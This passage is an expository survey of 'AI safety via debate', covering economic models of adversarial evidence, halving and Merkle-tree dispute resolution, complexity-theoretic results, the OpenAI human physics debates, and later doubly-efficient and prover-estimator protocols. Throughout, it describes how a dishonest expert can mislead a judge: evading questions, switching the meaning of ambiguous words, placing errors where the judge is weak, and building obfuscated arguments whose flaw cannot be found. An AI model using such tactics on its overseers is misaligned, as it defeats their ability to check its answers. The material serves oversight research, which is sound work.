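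Other economists reached less favourable conclusions about adversarial procedures. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compared an adversarial court, where the parties are better informed, with an idealised investigator, who is neutral, and found that neither was always better. Their court relies on the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence, while their investigator takes the average of a sample.

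### What people did in the laboratory

Shin's argument requires an arbitrator who draws the right conclusion from silence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, tested whether people do this. Participants decided disputes over a sum of money under either an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure. Block and Parker looked at the cases in which the decisive facts never came out, because silence should matter there.

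The decision-makers did not reason as Shin's theory requires. Those in the adversarial procedure were also more likely than the others to split the money equally. In the dispute over the wall, an equal split would ignore what the builder's silence reveals. An AI judge with the same habit would weaken the training signal by giving each expert about half the reward, whoever was right.

*Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* reports other experiments, in which competition did better. Participants acted as jurors, and competition between the experts they heard improved their decisions, contrary to what cheap-talk models had led the experimenters to expect. Christiano's doubts about using people as a stand-in for machines apply here too.

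### Five facts and time for two

Even when nobody can lie, a judge may not have time to hear everything. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) worked out the best rules for a small example. Five facts bear on a decision, and each favours one of two experts. The judge wants to side with the expert favoured by at least three facts, but has time to hear only two. The experts know all five facts and can cite only those that favour them. There are 32 possible combinations, and Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many lead to the wrong decision.

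Suppose only one expert speaks and wins by citing any two facts. The judge is then wrong in the ten cases where the speaker has exactly two. A better rule is to divide the five facts into a group of three and a group of two, and to require both cited facts to come from the same group. A speaker with at least three facts always has two in the same group, so a deserving speaker never loses. An undeserving speaker wins only if their two facts are in the same group, so the judge is wrong in only four cases.

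If both experts speak at the same time and cite one fact each, even the best rule leads to five errors on average. If they take turns, the best rule leads to only three. This is one such rule:

| Fact the first expert cites | Replies that win for the second expert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

All five facts carry equal weight, but fact 2 defeats fact 1 and fact 3 does not. The rule works because the judge can also infer from a reply what the expert could not say. If the second expert answers fact 1 with fact 3, the judge can conclude that fact 2 was not available.

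People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could reply with a report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the stronger reply. Someone who skips Wednesday appears to be admitting that the opponent's channel was better that day.

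But the sequential debate's advantage is small and depends on a rule that nobody would use in practice. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a rule that people could state in ordinary language, using five cities as the facts. The cities are divided into two groups, those in the Far East and those elsewhere, and an expert has to answer evidence about one city with evidence about another in the same group. This rule leads to seven errors, while an equally simple rule for one speaker, who has to cite two cities from the same group, leads to only four. A judge who can apply only simple rules may therefore do better without the second expert.

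The judge can avoid all mistakes if the experts may make claims without proving them. Suppose the first expert claims that three facts are in its favour, and the second wins only by showing that one of them is not. If the first expert has three favourable facts, the second can't refute any of them. If it doesn't, any list of three must contain a false claim, which the second expert can expose. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this scheme only in passing, because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate. It is their most promising result for debate between AI systems, since the judge can settle a claim about several facts by checking just one.

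In a related 1995 model by Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi, experts can make claims and produce evidence to refute each other's claims. Even if the experts can prove very little, there is an equilibrium in which the judge believes one expert's claim unless the other refutes it.

### When the judge cannot check the claims or follow the reasoning

When the experts have information the judge lacks, the assumption most likely to fail is that experts cannot invent facts, because a language model can make up a document as easily as it can quote one. Experimenters can partly fix this by marking which quotations appear in the text the judge can't see, but this doesn't verify what an expert concludes from them.

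A reasoning gap causes a different problem. The naive consumer in the pension example didn't know which documents existed, but could work out what to do after seeing all four. Someone judging a difficult mathematics problem may have the whole problem and a complete solution and still not know whether the answer is right. The experts disagree about what the visible material implies and have no hidden facts to disclose, so Milgrom and Roberts's argument doesn't help.

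In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) studied a court that hears each side's interpretation of the same evidence and can't tell perfectly which fits better. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but pays more if it does. According to the published version, *Adversarial Decision Making* (2016), the court's decisions are biased in favour of the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias may not carry over to a debate that rewards every win equally, however extreme the claim. But the judge in such a debate also can't tell perfectly which interpretation is better, and the experts can exploit that.

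The economic models can also fail when the experts don't know the truth. Krishna and Morgan assume that the experts know it perfectly, and the challenger in the pension example already had the damaging documents. A challenger that hasn't noticed the error in a proof can't reveal it, however strongly it is rewarded for winning. Elasky and colleagues found the same limit with AI models.

Even the scheme with three claims and one refutation requires a judge who can recognise the refutation. Checking whether a fund has a yearly charge is easy once someone points to the right page. But if the challenger says that step 40 of a proof doesn't follow from step 39, and the recommender disagrees, the judge needs a way to break that disagreement into smaller ones until it reaches a step it can check.

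## How a debate reduces a large question to one the judge can check

If two experts follow the same procedure from the same starting point and reach different results, they must have differed on at least one step. A judge who can't follow the whole procedure can make the experts narrow their disagreement to a single step, and then check only that step.

### Halving a disputed computation

In *Advisor games*, Christiano applies this idea to two advisors who disagree about the output of an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm takes 1,048,576 steps, which is too many for the judge to repeat. The advisors agree about what the computer's memory contained before the first step, and disagree about what it contained after the last. The judge can find a disputed step as follows:

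1. The judge asks both advisors what the memory contained halfway, after step 524,288.
2. If their answers match, the judge keeps the second half of the computation. If their answers differ, the judge keeps the first half.
3. The judge asks about the middle of the remaining part, and continues in the same way until only one step is left.

The advisors agree about the memory at the start of whichever half the judge keeps and disagree about the memory at its end, so that half must contain a disputed step. Halving 1,048,576 steps 20 times leaves a single step. That step may be as simple as adding two numbers, which the judge can do alone. A computation about a thousand times as long needs only ten more halvings.

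The memory may hold billions of values, so the advisors can't show all of it to the judge each time. They also must not be able to change their claims about what it contains. Otherwise, an advisor who was about to lose on the last step could claim that the memory had contained something else.

Merkle trees solve both problems. They rely on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string. A good hash function is collision-resistant, which *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) defines to mean that finding two different inputs with the same hash is computationally infeasible. An advisor divides the memory into pieces and hashes each piece, then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. The advisor gives the judge only the root, which commits the advisor to the entire contents of the memory.

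To reveal one piece later, the advisor shows it together with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For a memory of 1,048,576 pieces, that means 20 hashes. The judge recalculates the root from the piece and these hashes, and if the advisor has altered the piece, the result won't match the original root. The two advisors have given the same root for the memory before the disputed step and different roots for the memory after it. The judge asks for the few pieces the step uses, checks them against the agreed root, carries out the step, and calculates which of the two later roots is correct.

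Blockchain developers use the same technique to settle disputes about computations. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes a version in which one party posts several roots at once and the other names the first wrong one. With 32 roots in each round, four rounds are enough to narrow a dispute over 1,048,576 steps to a single step.

The search begins only if somebody disagrees. *Specular* (2022) describes a client with little computing power that gives a computation to two servers and accepts the result if they agree. This is safe only if at least one server is honest, because two dishonest servers could report the same false result.

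### Following an algorithm and deserving trust

The halving procedure exposes what Christiano calls a "glaring flaw" in advisor games. The friendly advisor can run an algorithm known to work, and the judge can trust whichever advisor proves that they ran it. The adversarial advisor can't defeat this strategy, but the judge learns only that a particular algorithm produced the decision. The judge still has to trust that the algorithm makes good decisions, whereas Christiano had wanted "to avoid trusting algorithms, not to avoid trusting implementations of those algorithms."

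For example, suppose a diagnostic program learned from records in which most patients scanned on one hospital's machine had pneumonia, so it now reports pneumonia whenever a scan comes from that machine. An advisor could prove that the program outputs "pneumonia" for a certain patient, and every step of the proof would be correct, but the patient might be healthy.

Christiano suggests four ways to rule out this strategy:

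- Limit how much the advisors can record about their training, or how much of it they can rerun. They then can't prove that they followed a particular training procedure and have to justify the decision more directly.
- Keep the judge from knowing anything specific about the friendly advisor's algorithm, including how well it has performed. The judge may still get a short briefing on how to read the explanations.
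- Require a simple judging procedure, or one that would also work for many other algorithms and tasks.
- Leave the rules alone, but inspect each solution to see whether it would still work if the underlying algorithm failed.

He found none of these very satisfactory. The last, which he described as requiring a solution to "be a good sport," relies on somebody recognising an unfair solution when they see it. He also doubted that choosing among them was worthwhile before there were algorithms that could plausibly satisfy any of them.

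### Dividing the question instead of the algorithm

The objection is weaker if the judge can see for themselves why the answer to the whole question depends on the answers to its parts. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. The number of primes below 16 is the number below 8 plus the number from 8 to 15, whatever algorithm anyone used to count them.

There are six primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the recommender claims there are seven. The recommender has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the challenger chooses a half where the number is wrong. If the recommender says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15, the challenger chooses the upper half. The debate might continue like this:

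| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Primes in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

At the end, the recommender has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 times 5. The recommender could have put the false claim elsewhere but couldn't have avoided making one, because two correct numbers would have added up to six. Before this last check, the judge only has to add. If the range contained all the numbers below 2<sup>100</sup>, which has 31 digits, the debate would need 100 halvings.

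In Christiano's case, the judge finds the disputed half by comparing two reports. Here only the recommender reports numbers, so the challenger has to know which half is wrong. A real expert may not be able to tell, and an opponent can exploit this with an obfuscated argument.

### What a judge can settle alone, with one expert and with two

Irving and colleagues asked how much harder a question can be than the judge's checks. They replaced the human judge with a computer program and used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

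The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in "polynomial time," meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, a question of 1,000 characters takes about a million steps. A judge who works in polynomial time without help can settle only the questions in P.

NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. For example, a school might ask whether it can fit its exams into ten time slots without giving any pupil two exams at once. Finding a suitable timetable may mean trying a huge number of combinations, but anyone can quickly check a timetable for clashes. An expert can convince the judge that a suitable timetable exists by showing one. If none exists, the expert has nothing similar to show.

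PSPACE contains the questions a program can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the program takes. The program can reuse its memory, so it may run for an exponential number of steps. One such question is how many primes there are in a huge range, because the program can test one number at a time and keep only the running total. Another is who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the number of turns is limited.

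Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than P, but nobody has proved that the two differ.

Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer from a debate between perfect players. The number of turns is at most polynomial in the question's length.

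### Why alternating moves add power

Suppose a consumer asks whether either of two pension funds would serve them well no matter when they retire. The possible outcomes are:

| | Early retirement | Late retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | Bad | Good |
| Fund B | Good | Good |

The recommender chooses a row, the challenger chooses a column, and the judge looks only at the outcome in that row and column. If the recommender names fund A, the challenger wins by choosing early retirement, because fund A is bad for it. If the recommender names fund B, the challenger loses because the outcomes in both columns are good. If fund B were also bad for early retirement, the challenger could defeat either recommendation.

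A single expert who could show the judge only one outcome might point to fund A with late retirement. The judge would see a good result without learning that fund A can turn out badly. In symbols, one expert can show that

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

which means that there is some evidence *x* for which the judge *H* answers "yes" to question *q*. A recommender and a challenger with one turn each can settle whether

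∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is some recommendation *x* that survives every objection *y*. Each further pair of turns adds another "there is" and another "for every."

With only four outcomes, one expert could show them all. But in a debate with 50 turns for each side and two options at every turn, a complete defence of the recommendation would have to cover 2<sup>50</sup> sequences of objections, more than a quadrillion. The judge reads only one sequence of 100 moves. This is enough if the challenger plays perfectly, because the challenger would have used a winning objection if one existed.

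Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice watching strong Go players. The novice can't say why a move is good, but can check that both players follow the rules and can count the score at the end.

### Why one expert is not enough

A classical theorem states that a single powerful expert, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if the judge can ask the expert random questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the theorem requires an exact mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has such a description if part of the computation consists of asking a person whether a contract clause is fair. The 2018 debate result still holds in this case, because the judge only has to ask the person about the clause at the end of the debate.

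Even so, Chen and colleagues found that one expert can be enough for a "robust" computation, whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers are wrong. For example, if an expert has to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result, a judge who checks 300 at random will find at least one of the false answers about 95% of the time. The full method also includes a check that the expert asked the right questions. It can't work for every computation, because some results depend on every answer being correct. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) adds that these single-expert methods require substantially more work from the judge than debate does.

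### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with complexity classes as an analogy, meant to show that the judge's limits need not restrict what a model can learn. They didn't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

The theorem assumes perfect play, so the experts need unlimited computing power and never miss a winning objection. It guarantees that the honest side has a winning strategy, but doesn't show how an expert could find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theory for neglecting this problem. Earlier work usually analyses experts who already know how the judge decides, whereas experts in training have to learn this from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues found cases in which opposing experts can never learn the right answers, although cooperating experts would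 learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

The judge must also be right about every small step, because a dishonest expert can choose where to put the error. In Christiano's example, if the judge can add but often makes mistakes when subtracting negative numbers, a dishonest advisor will introduce the false result at a step that subtracts a negative number. The 20 halvings will then end at that step, which the judge may get wrong.

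Lechner and colleagues also study how wrong verdicts affect learning. For any number *d* greater than 1, they construct a problem that the best deterministic learner can master with *d* mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge may give *k* wrong verdicts, every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. The constructed problems are worst cases, so they don't show how often judging errors do this much damage in practice.

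Human judges may also have to check steps that contain words they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in which one expert says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. The debate comes down to whether "the free functor from Set to Group" is unique. The experts agree that this functor is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor," that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. The expert who said the first mistake was in Lemma 23.8 can't respond by attacking an earlier statement. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this example, and asked whether people can really check such statements without missing a hidden flaw.

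Following a single line of argument is also harder when an answer depends on many pieces of evidence. One expert can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts can simply be added together, as with the primes, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure that it works in general.

Questions that involve chance cause another problem. Suppose the experts simulate 20 coin flips, and a dishonest expert reports heads every time. The chance of 20 heads in a row is one in 1,048,576, but a judge who checks only one flip will find nothing wrong, because each flip is plausible by itself. The theorem applies again if the question specifies the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to debate that way, and they left the problem open.

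### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem limits the judge to polynomial time, which can still be far more time than a person has. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how little a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. They call this minimum the problem's Debate Query Complexity, and it counts the bits (0s and 1s) the judge reads from both the question and the debate.

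Their main technique is cross-examination. Any computation can be written as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An "and" gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. One expert writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its claimed value, and its two inputs. If the circuit has 1,048,576 gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits and the judge reads 23 bits in all. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge needs to read at most

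log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3

bits. Cross-examination replaces the 20 rounds of halving with one objection, but the first expert has to write down more than a million values.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the same technique to the judge's work. After an ordinary debate, one expert writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have made to reach a verdict. The other expert points to an error in it, and the judge checks only that gate. With this method, the number of bits the judge must read for any problem in PSPACE grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The researchers also prove the converse, that any problem the judge can decide by reading so few bits is in a small extension of PSPACE that gives the judge some fixed advice for each length of question.

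The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer can depend on any of the question's *n* bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them. A judge who reads ℓ bits, using each to decide where to look next, can reach fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> places across all the paths those reads could take. So ℓ must be at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*), which is about 20 for a question of a million bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 bits are enough for a question of that size, however complex the computation. Their formula supports this only when the circuit has roughly as many gates as the question has bits. If checking the debate takes a circuit with *n*<sup>2</sup> (a trillion) gates, the formula gives about 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

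A judge who chooses at random what to read saves at most a few bits. This is compatible with an older result by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), who proved that a judge who makes random choices can settle any problem in PSPACE after reading a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long the question is. They counted only what the judge reads of the debate, while the 2026 count also includes what the judge reads of the question.

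Proving that a judge needs to read slightly more would also make progress on a famous open problem. Computer scientists have long tried to show that particular problems require large circuits, but the most they have proved necessary for any explicitly described problem in NP is about 5*n* gates. If someone proved that a problem in NP requires the judge to read at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) + 6 bits, it would follow that the problem needs at least 8*n* gates, because log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits are always enough for a problem that a circuit of *s* gates can solve.

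The number of bits measures how much a human judge must read, but not how hard the material is to judge. In the example, 20 of the 23 bits only identify where to look, and the other three are trivial to check. If the last step is instead to decide whether a contract clause is fair, the judge may have little to read and still find the decision difficult. The results also assume experts with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's work stays this small without that assumption, and whether debates between real language models show the same pattern.

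### A debate that checks parts at random

In the debates described so far, the challenger has to find the false part of an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the challenger doesn't need to know where the false part is. The recommender divides a claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. The challenger then either shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few smaller claims, in which case the recommender loses, or picks one at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

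For example, suppose a modelling assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. The recommender says that 66 papers meet both conditions. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so the recommender has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of finding a false claim. After ten independent picks, the chance is about 95%.

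Now suppose the recommender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false claim would reverse the majority, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The challenger can object that the argument is too sensitive and win immediately. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements shouldn't fail when one of them is wrong.

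A quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this. If the conclusion is false, the best way of picking a smaller claim at random has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. In the example, ρ is about 4 when the recommender claims 66 papers and 50 when it claims 50. The challenger can calculate ρ from the recommender's claims and the rule for combining them, without knowing which claims are true.

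The chance of reaching a false claim shrinks with each round, so the debate has to be repeated. After *d* rounds the chance is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, and 147 debates have at least a 90% chance. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so this takes 147 judgements. If every claim divides into 99 smaller ones, checking everything would take 99<sup>3</sup> judgements, or nearly a million.

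An honest recommender who can find a suitable way to divide the claim always wins. If the recommender's answer is false, a challenger who follows the protocol will almost certainly win once the debate has been repeated enough times. Both guarantees hold whatever the opponent does, and they hold for each question, not just on average.

Li and colleagues call the protocol "instance-optimal," meaning that no other protocol can do substantially better on any particular question, given how sensitive the best way of dividing it is. An ordinary optimality result might show only that some very hard questions require this many human judgements, while a different method could use far fewer on easier ones. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, any method that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52 human judgements. If it used fewer, changing some of the answers it rarely requests could reverse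 the correct conclusion without the method reliably detecting it.

This proof treats human judgement as a black box, so a protocol can use a person's verdict but has no access to how the person reaches it. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to relax this assumption, though they think it implausible that anyone could write human judgement as a program.

The protocol doesn't help with arguments that fail if any one step is wrong. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps is an extreme case, because ρ is 1,000 and checking a random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single flaw. The challenger then has to work out which step is false, as in the 2018 theorem. Li and colleagues point out that this can take far more computation than constructing the argument.

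## Arguments too long to refute and protocols designed against them

Researchers learned how serious this problem is by watching people debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In these experiments, two people who understood a physics puzzle argued about it before a judge who didn't.

### Physics debates between people

One expert defended the correct answer and argued honestly throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed unfamiliar concepts but little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water.)

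Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Their first judges were online workers, who rushed, and they planned to compare them statistically with judges who read only a single explanation. But debates still failed too often when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so the researchers decided that honest debaters needed an advantage large enough to see without statistics. They tested new rules mostly within their own team, so they describe tricks that kept working but don't report measured error rates.

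In free-form debates, a dishonest expert could evade questions. In one debate, the honest expert asked what would happen if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges found it hard to track which points were still open. Dishonest experts also divided problems in misleading ways, so they could make only true statements and still reach the wrong answer. The honest expert was busy attacking their argument and never got to explain the right one.

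The researchers therefore introduced a stricter format:

1. Both experts write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four explicit claims.
2. Each expert objects to particular claims in the other's argument, or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each expert accepts or disputes the objections to their own argument.
4. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no disputed objection remains, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

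This made it harder to evade a question, but an argument had to fit into 250 characters, and short statements are often ambiguous. In an example from *Writeup*, the dishonest expert claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The expert argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10." If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the expert has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The expert can switch to whichever meaning answers the current objection. In the physics debates, dishonest experts did this with "the iceberg," which could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air trapped in it.

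The remedy was cross-examination, in which an expert may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has to say whether "between" includes 5 without knowing which claim the questioner will attack. If its answers are consistent, the questioner knows which claim to dispute, and if they aren't, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. A developer can get such a copy of a language model by deleting the later messages from its input. For people, the researchers proposed replaying the debate from an earlier point or questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

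### One false step in a hundred

These rules did not stop obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described later in 2020 in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument is false but has so many steps that even a strong opponent who knows it is wrong cannot find the flaw.

Suppose a recommender defends a false recommendation with 100 plausible steps. One step is false, and neither expert knows which. The challenger has worked out by other means that the conclusion is wrong, but the rules require it to name a step for the judge to check. It has a 1 in 100 chance of naming the false one, so the recommender wins 99% of these debates even if the judge never misjudges a step.

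The judge could believe the challenger without seeing the flaw, but a dishonest challenger could make the same complaint about a true argument with 100 steps. The judge could hardly tell the two cases apart, because every step in the true argument is correct and any step the judge checks in the false one has a 99% chance of being correct.

It may seem strange that someone could write such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the expert picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either expert knows. The expert then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F," which together imply F. Logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false:

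| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | True | False |
| "If A, then F" | False | True |

The expert can split each assertion again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which one.

Another example uses RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test can show that such a number has factors without finding them, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest expert claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest expert knows that at least one of these claims is false, but an expert who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would defeat a debate, because the honest expert might convince the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is little evidence that none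 exists.

The researchers were more worried about physics, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest expert could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. They looked for reliable signs of such arguments but found none. Obfuscated arguments are long, and one error can ruin them, but the same is true of many honest arguments. Obfuscated arguments also don't reflect how anyone would have reached the conclusion, but an honest expert who relies on intuition also has to build a different argument for a judge who lacks that intuition. The researchers began writing out two honest arguments. Each had about 30 claims when less than half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to rule correctly.

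A reader asked whether other physicists could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The experiments therefore don't show how often a fresh opponent would fail. But people were able to produce these arguments in ordinary language, which made the problem look less like an oddity of cryptography.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only if the experts could find a flaw by checking at random. The argument has to be either small enough for them to find a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws could make the conclusion false. Later protocols have tried both approaches.

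### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require the recommender to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger then names a step it considers wrong, as it would name a gate in a circuit. The judge checks only that step, consulting a person when the step depends on human judgement.

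A challenger can defeat the 100-step argument under this rule because it can check all 100 steps itself. The expert who lies about RSA-2048 can no longer assert in a single step that there are no factors below X. It would have to write out a failed division for every possible factor, and there are far too many to list.

"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest expert and the judge have a limited amount of work. If carrying out the full argument takes *T* steps, and each question to a person is at most *l* characters long, the theorem allows the following:

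| | Work allowed |
|---|---|
| Honest expert | Time proportional to *T* log *T* |
| Dishonest expert | Unlimited |
| Judge | Time proportional to *l* log *T*, and a number of human judgements that does not grow with *T* |

For an argument of 1,048,576 steps, log<sub>2</sub>(*T*) is 20, so the honest expert needs roughly 20 times as much computation as the argument itself, apart from a constant factor. With that much computation, the honest expert always wins, whichever side it is on. The 2018 theorem assumed that the honest expert had unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

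This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also analysed judgements that vary. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn and asks a model to review the existing studies, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. The recommender states that 75% of people would consider a particular study flawed. If the challenger disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people. The recommender wins if the share of the sample who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

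If nobody disputes the estimate, the experts make a random draw with a 75% chance of counting the study as flawed. A dishonest expert must not be able to rig the draw, so each expert names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 give 1.33, which becomes 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. The result is random if at least one expert chose at random, so nobody can report 20 heads in a row as in the 2018 example.

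When human judgements vary, the judge accepts a true answer with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer. If the probability that people answer "yes" changes by at most *δ* for every question in the argument, the probability that the whole argument ends in "yes" must also change by less than *Kδ*, for some number *K*. The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to *K*<sup>2</sup>. An argument of a million steps with *K* at 1,000 might therefore need about a million judgements, and the debate would save nothing.

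The theorem shows that the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but the number is large even when *K* is 1. The judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in the disputed probability, and the published protocol samples about 20 million judgements. Nobody tried to minimise the constants in the proof, so a practical version could use fewer judgements.

The larger limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. A model that submits a large piece of software would have to explain every part completely enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A system that recognises the right answer from experience may have no such explanation. Barnes and Christiano also remarked in 2020 that if experts can write out entire arguments, a model trained to imitate a human could check every step without any debate. Debate still has the advantage that a real person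 makes the decisive judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed obfuscated arguments as future work in their conference slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

### Letting the challenger be unsure

The challenger in the 100-step example has the useful information that one step is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. A protocol that makes the challenger name a single step discards this information.

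Experts who state probabilities need a reward that favours accurate ones. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest expert says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. When the claim turns out to be true, as it does 98% of the time, the dishonest expert appears to have given the better answer. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored experts by the logarithm of the probability they had given to what actually happened. Under this rule, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it loses on average.

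Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, built a whole protocol around such estimates. They call the recommender the prover and the challenger the estimator. A debate goes like this:

1. The recommender answers a yes-or-no question. The challenger states the probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a provisional answer, and the recommender earns a small reward if it matches its own.
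2. The recommender says whether the challenger's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then divides the question into smaller claims.
3. The challenger says how likely each combination of true and false claims is.
4. A random draw picks one of these combinations, and a fixed rule determines what it implies for the larger question. The recommender gains if the challenger's earlier probability was wrong in the direction it predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
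5. The recommender chooses one of the smaller claims, and the experts repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim.
6. In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

In symbols, the recommender's reward in each round after the first draw is

*w* · *s* · (*z* − *p*).

Here *p* is the challenger's earlier probability, and *z* is 1 if the draw or the person makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The prediction *s* is +1 for "too low," −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right." The stake *w* grows each round. The challenger's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign.

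In this protocol the recommender chooses which claim to examine, whereas in earlier protocols the challenger did. The recommender gains nothing by showing that a step is true unless the challenger gave that step too low a probability.

In the 100-step case, the challenger says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is false, and that all steps are equally likely to be the false one. These statements are consistent, so the recommender gains nothing from comparing them. It then has to pick a step, each of which the challenger has given a 99% chance of being true. If it says "too low," it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case. This averages to zero, so the challenger avoids a loss on average without finding the flaw.

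The challenger has to describe combinations of steps because giving each step its own probability would contradict its conclusion. If each of the 100 steps independently had a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 37%.

### When the challenger lies

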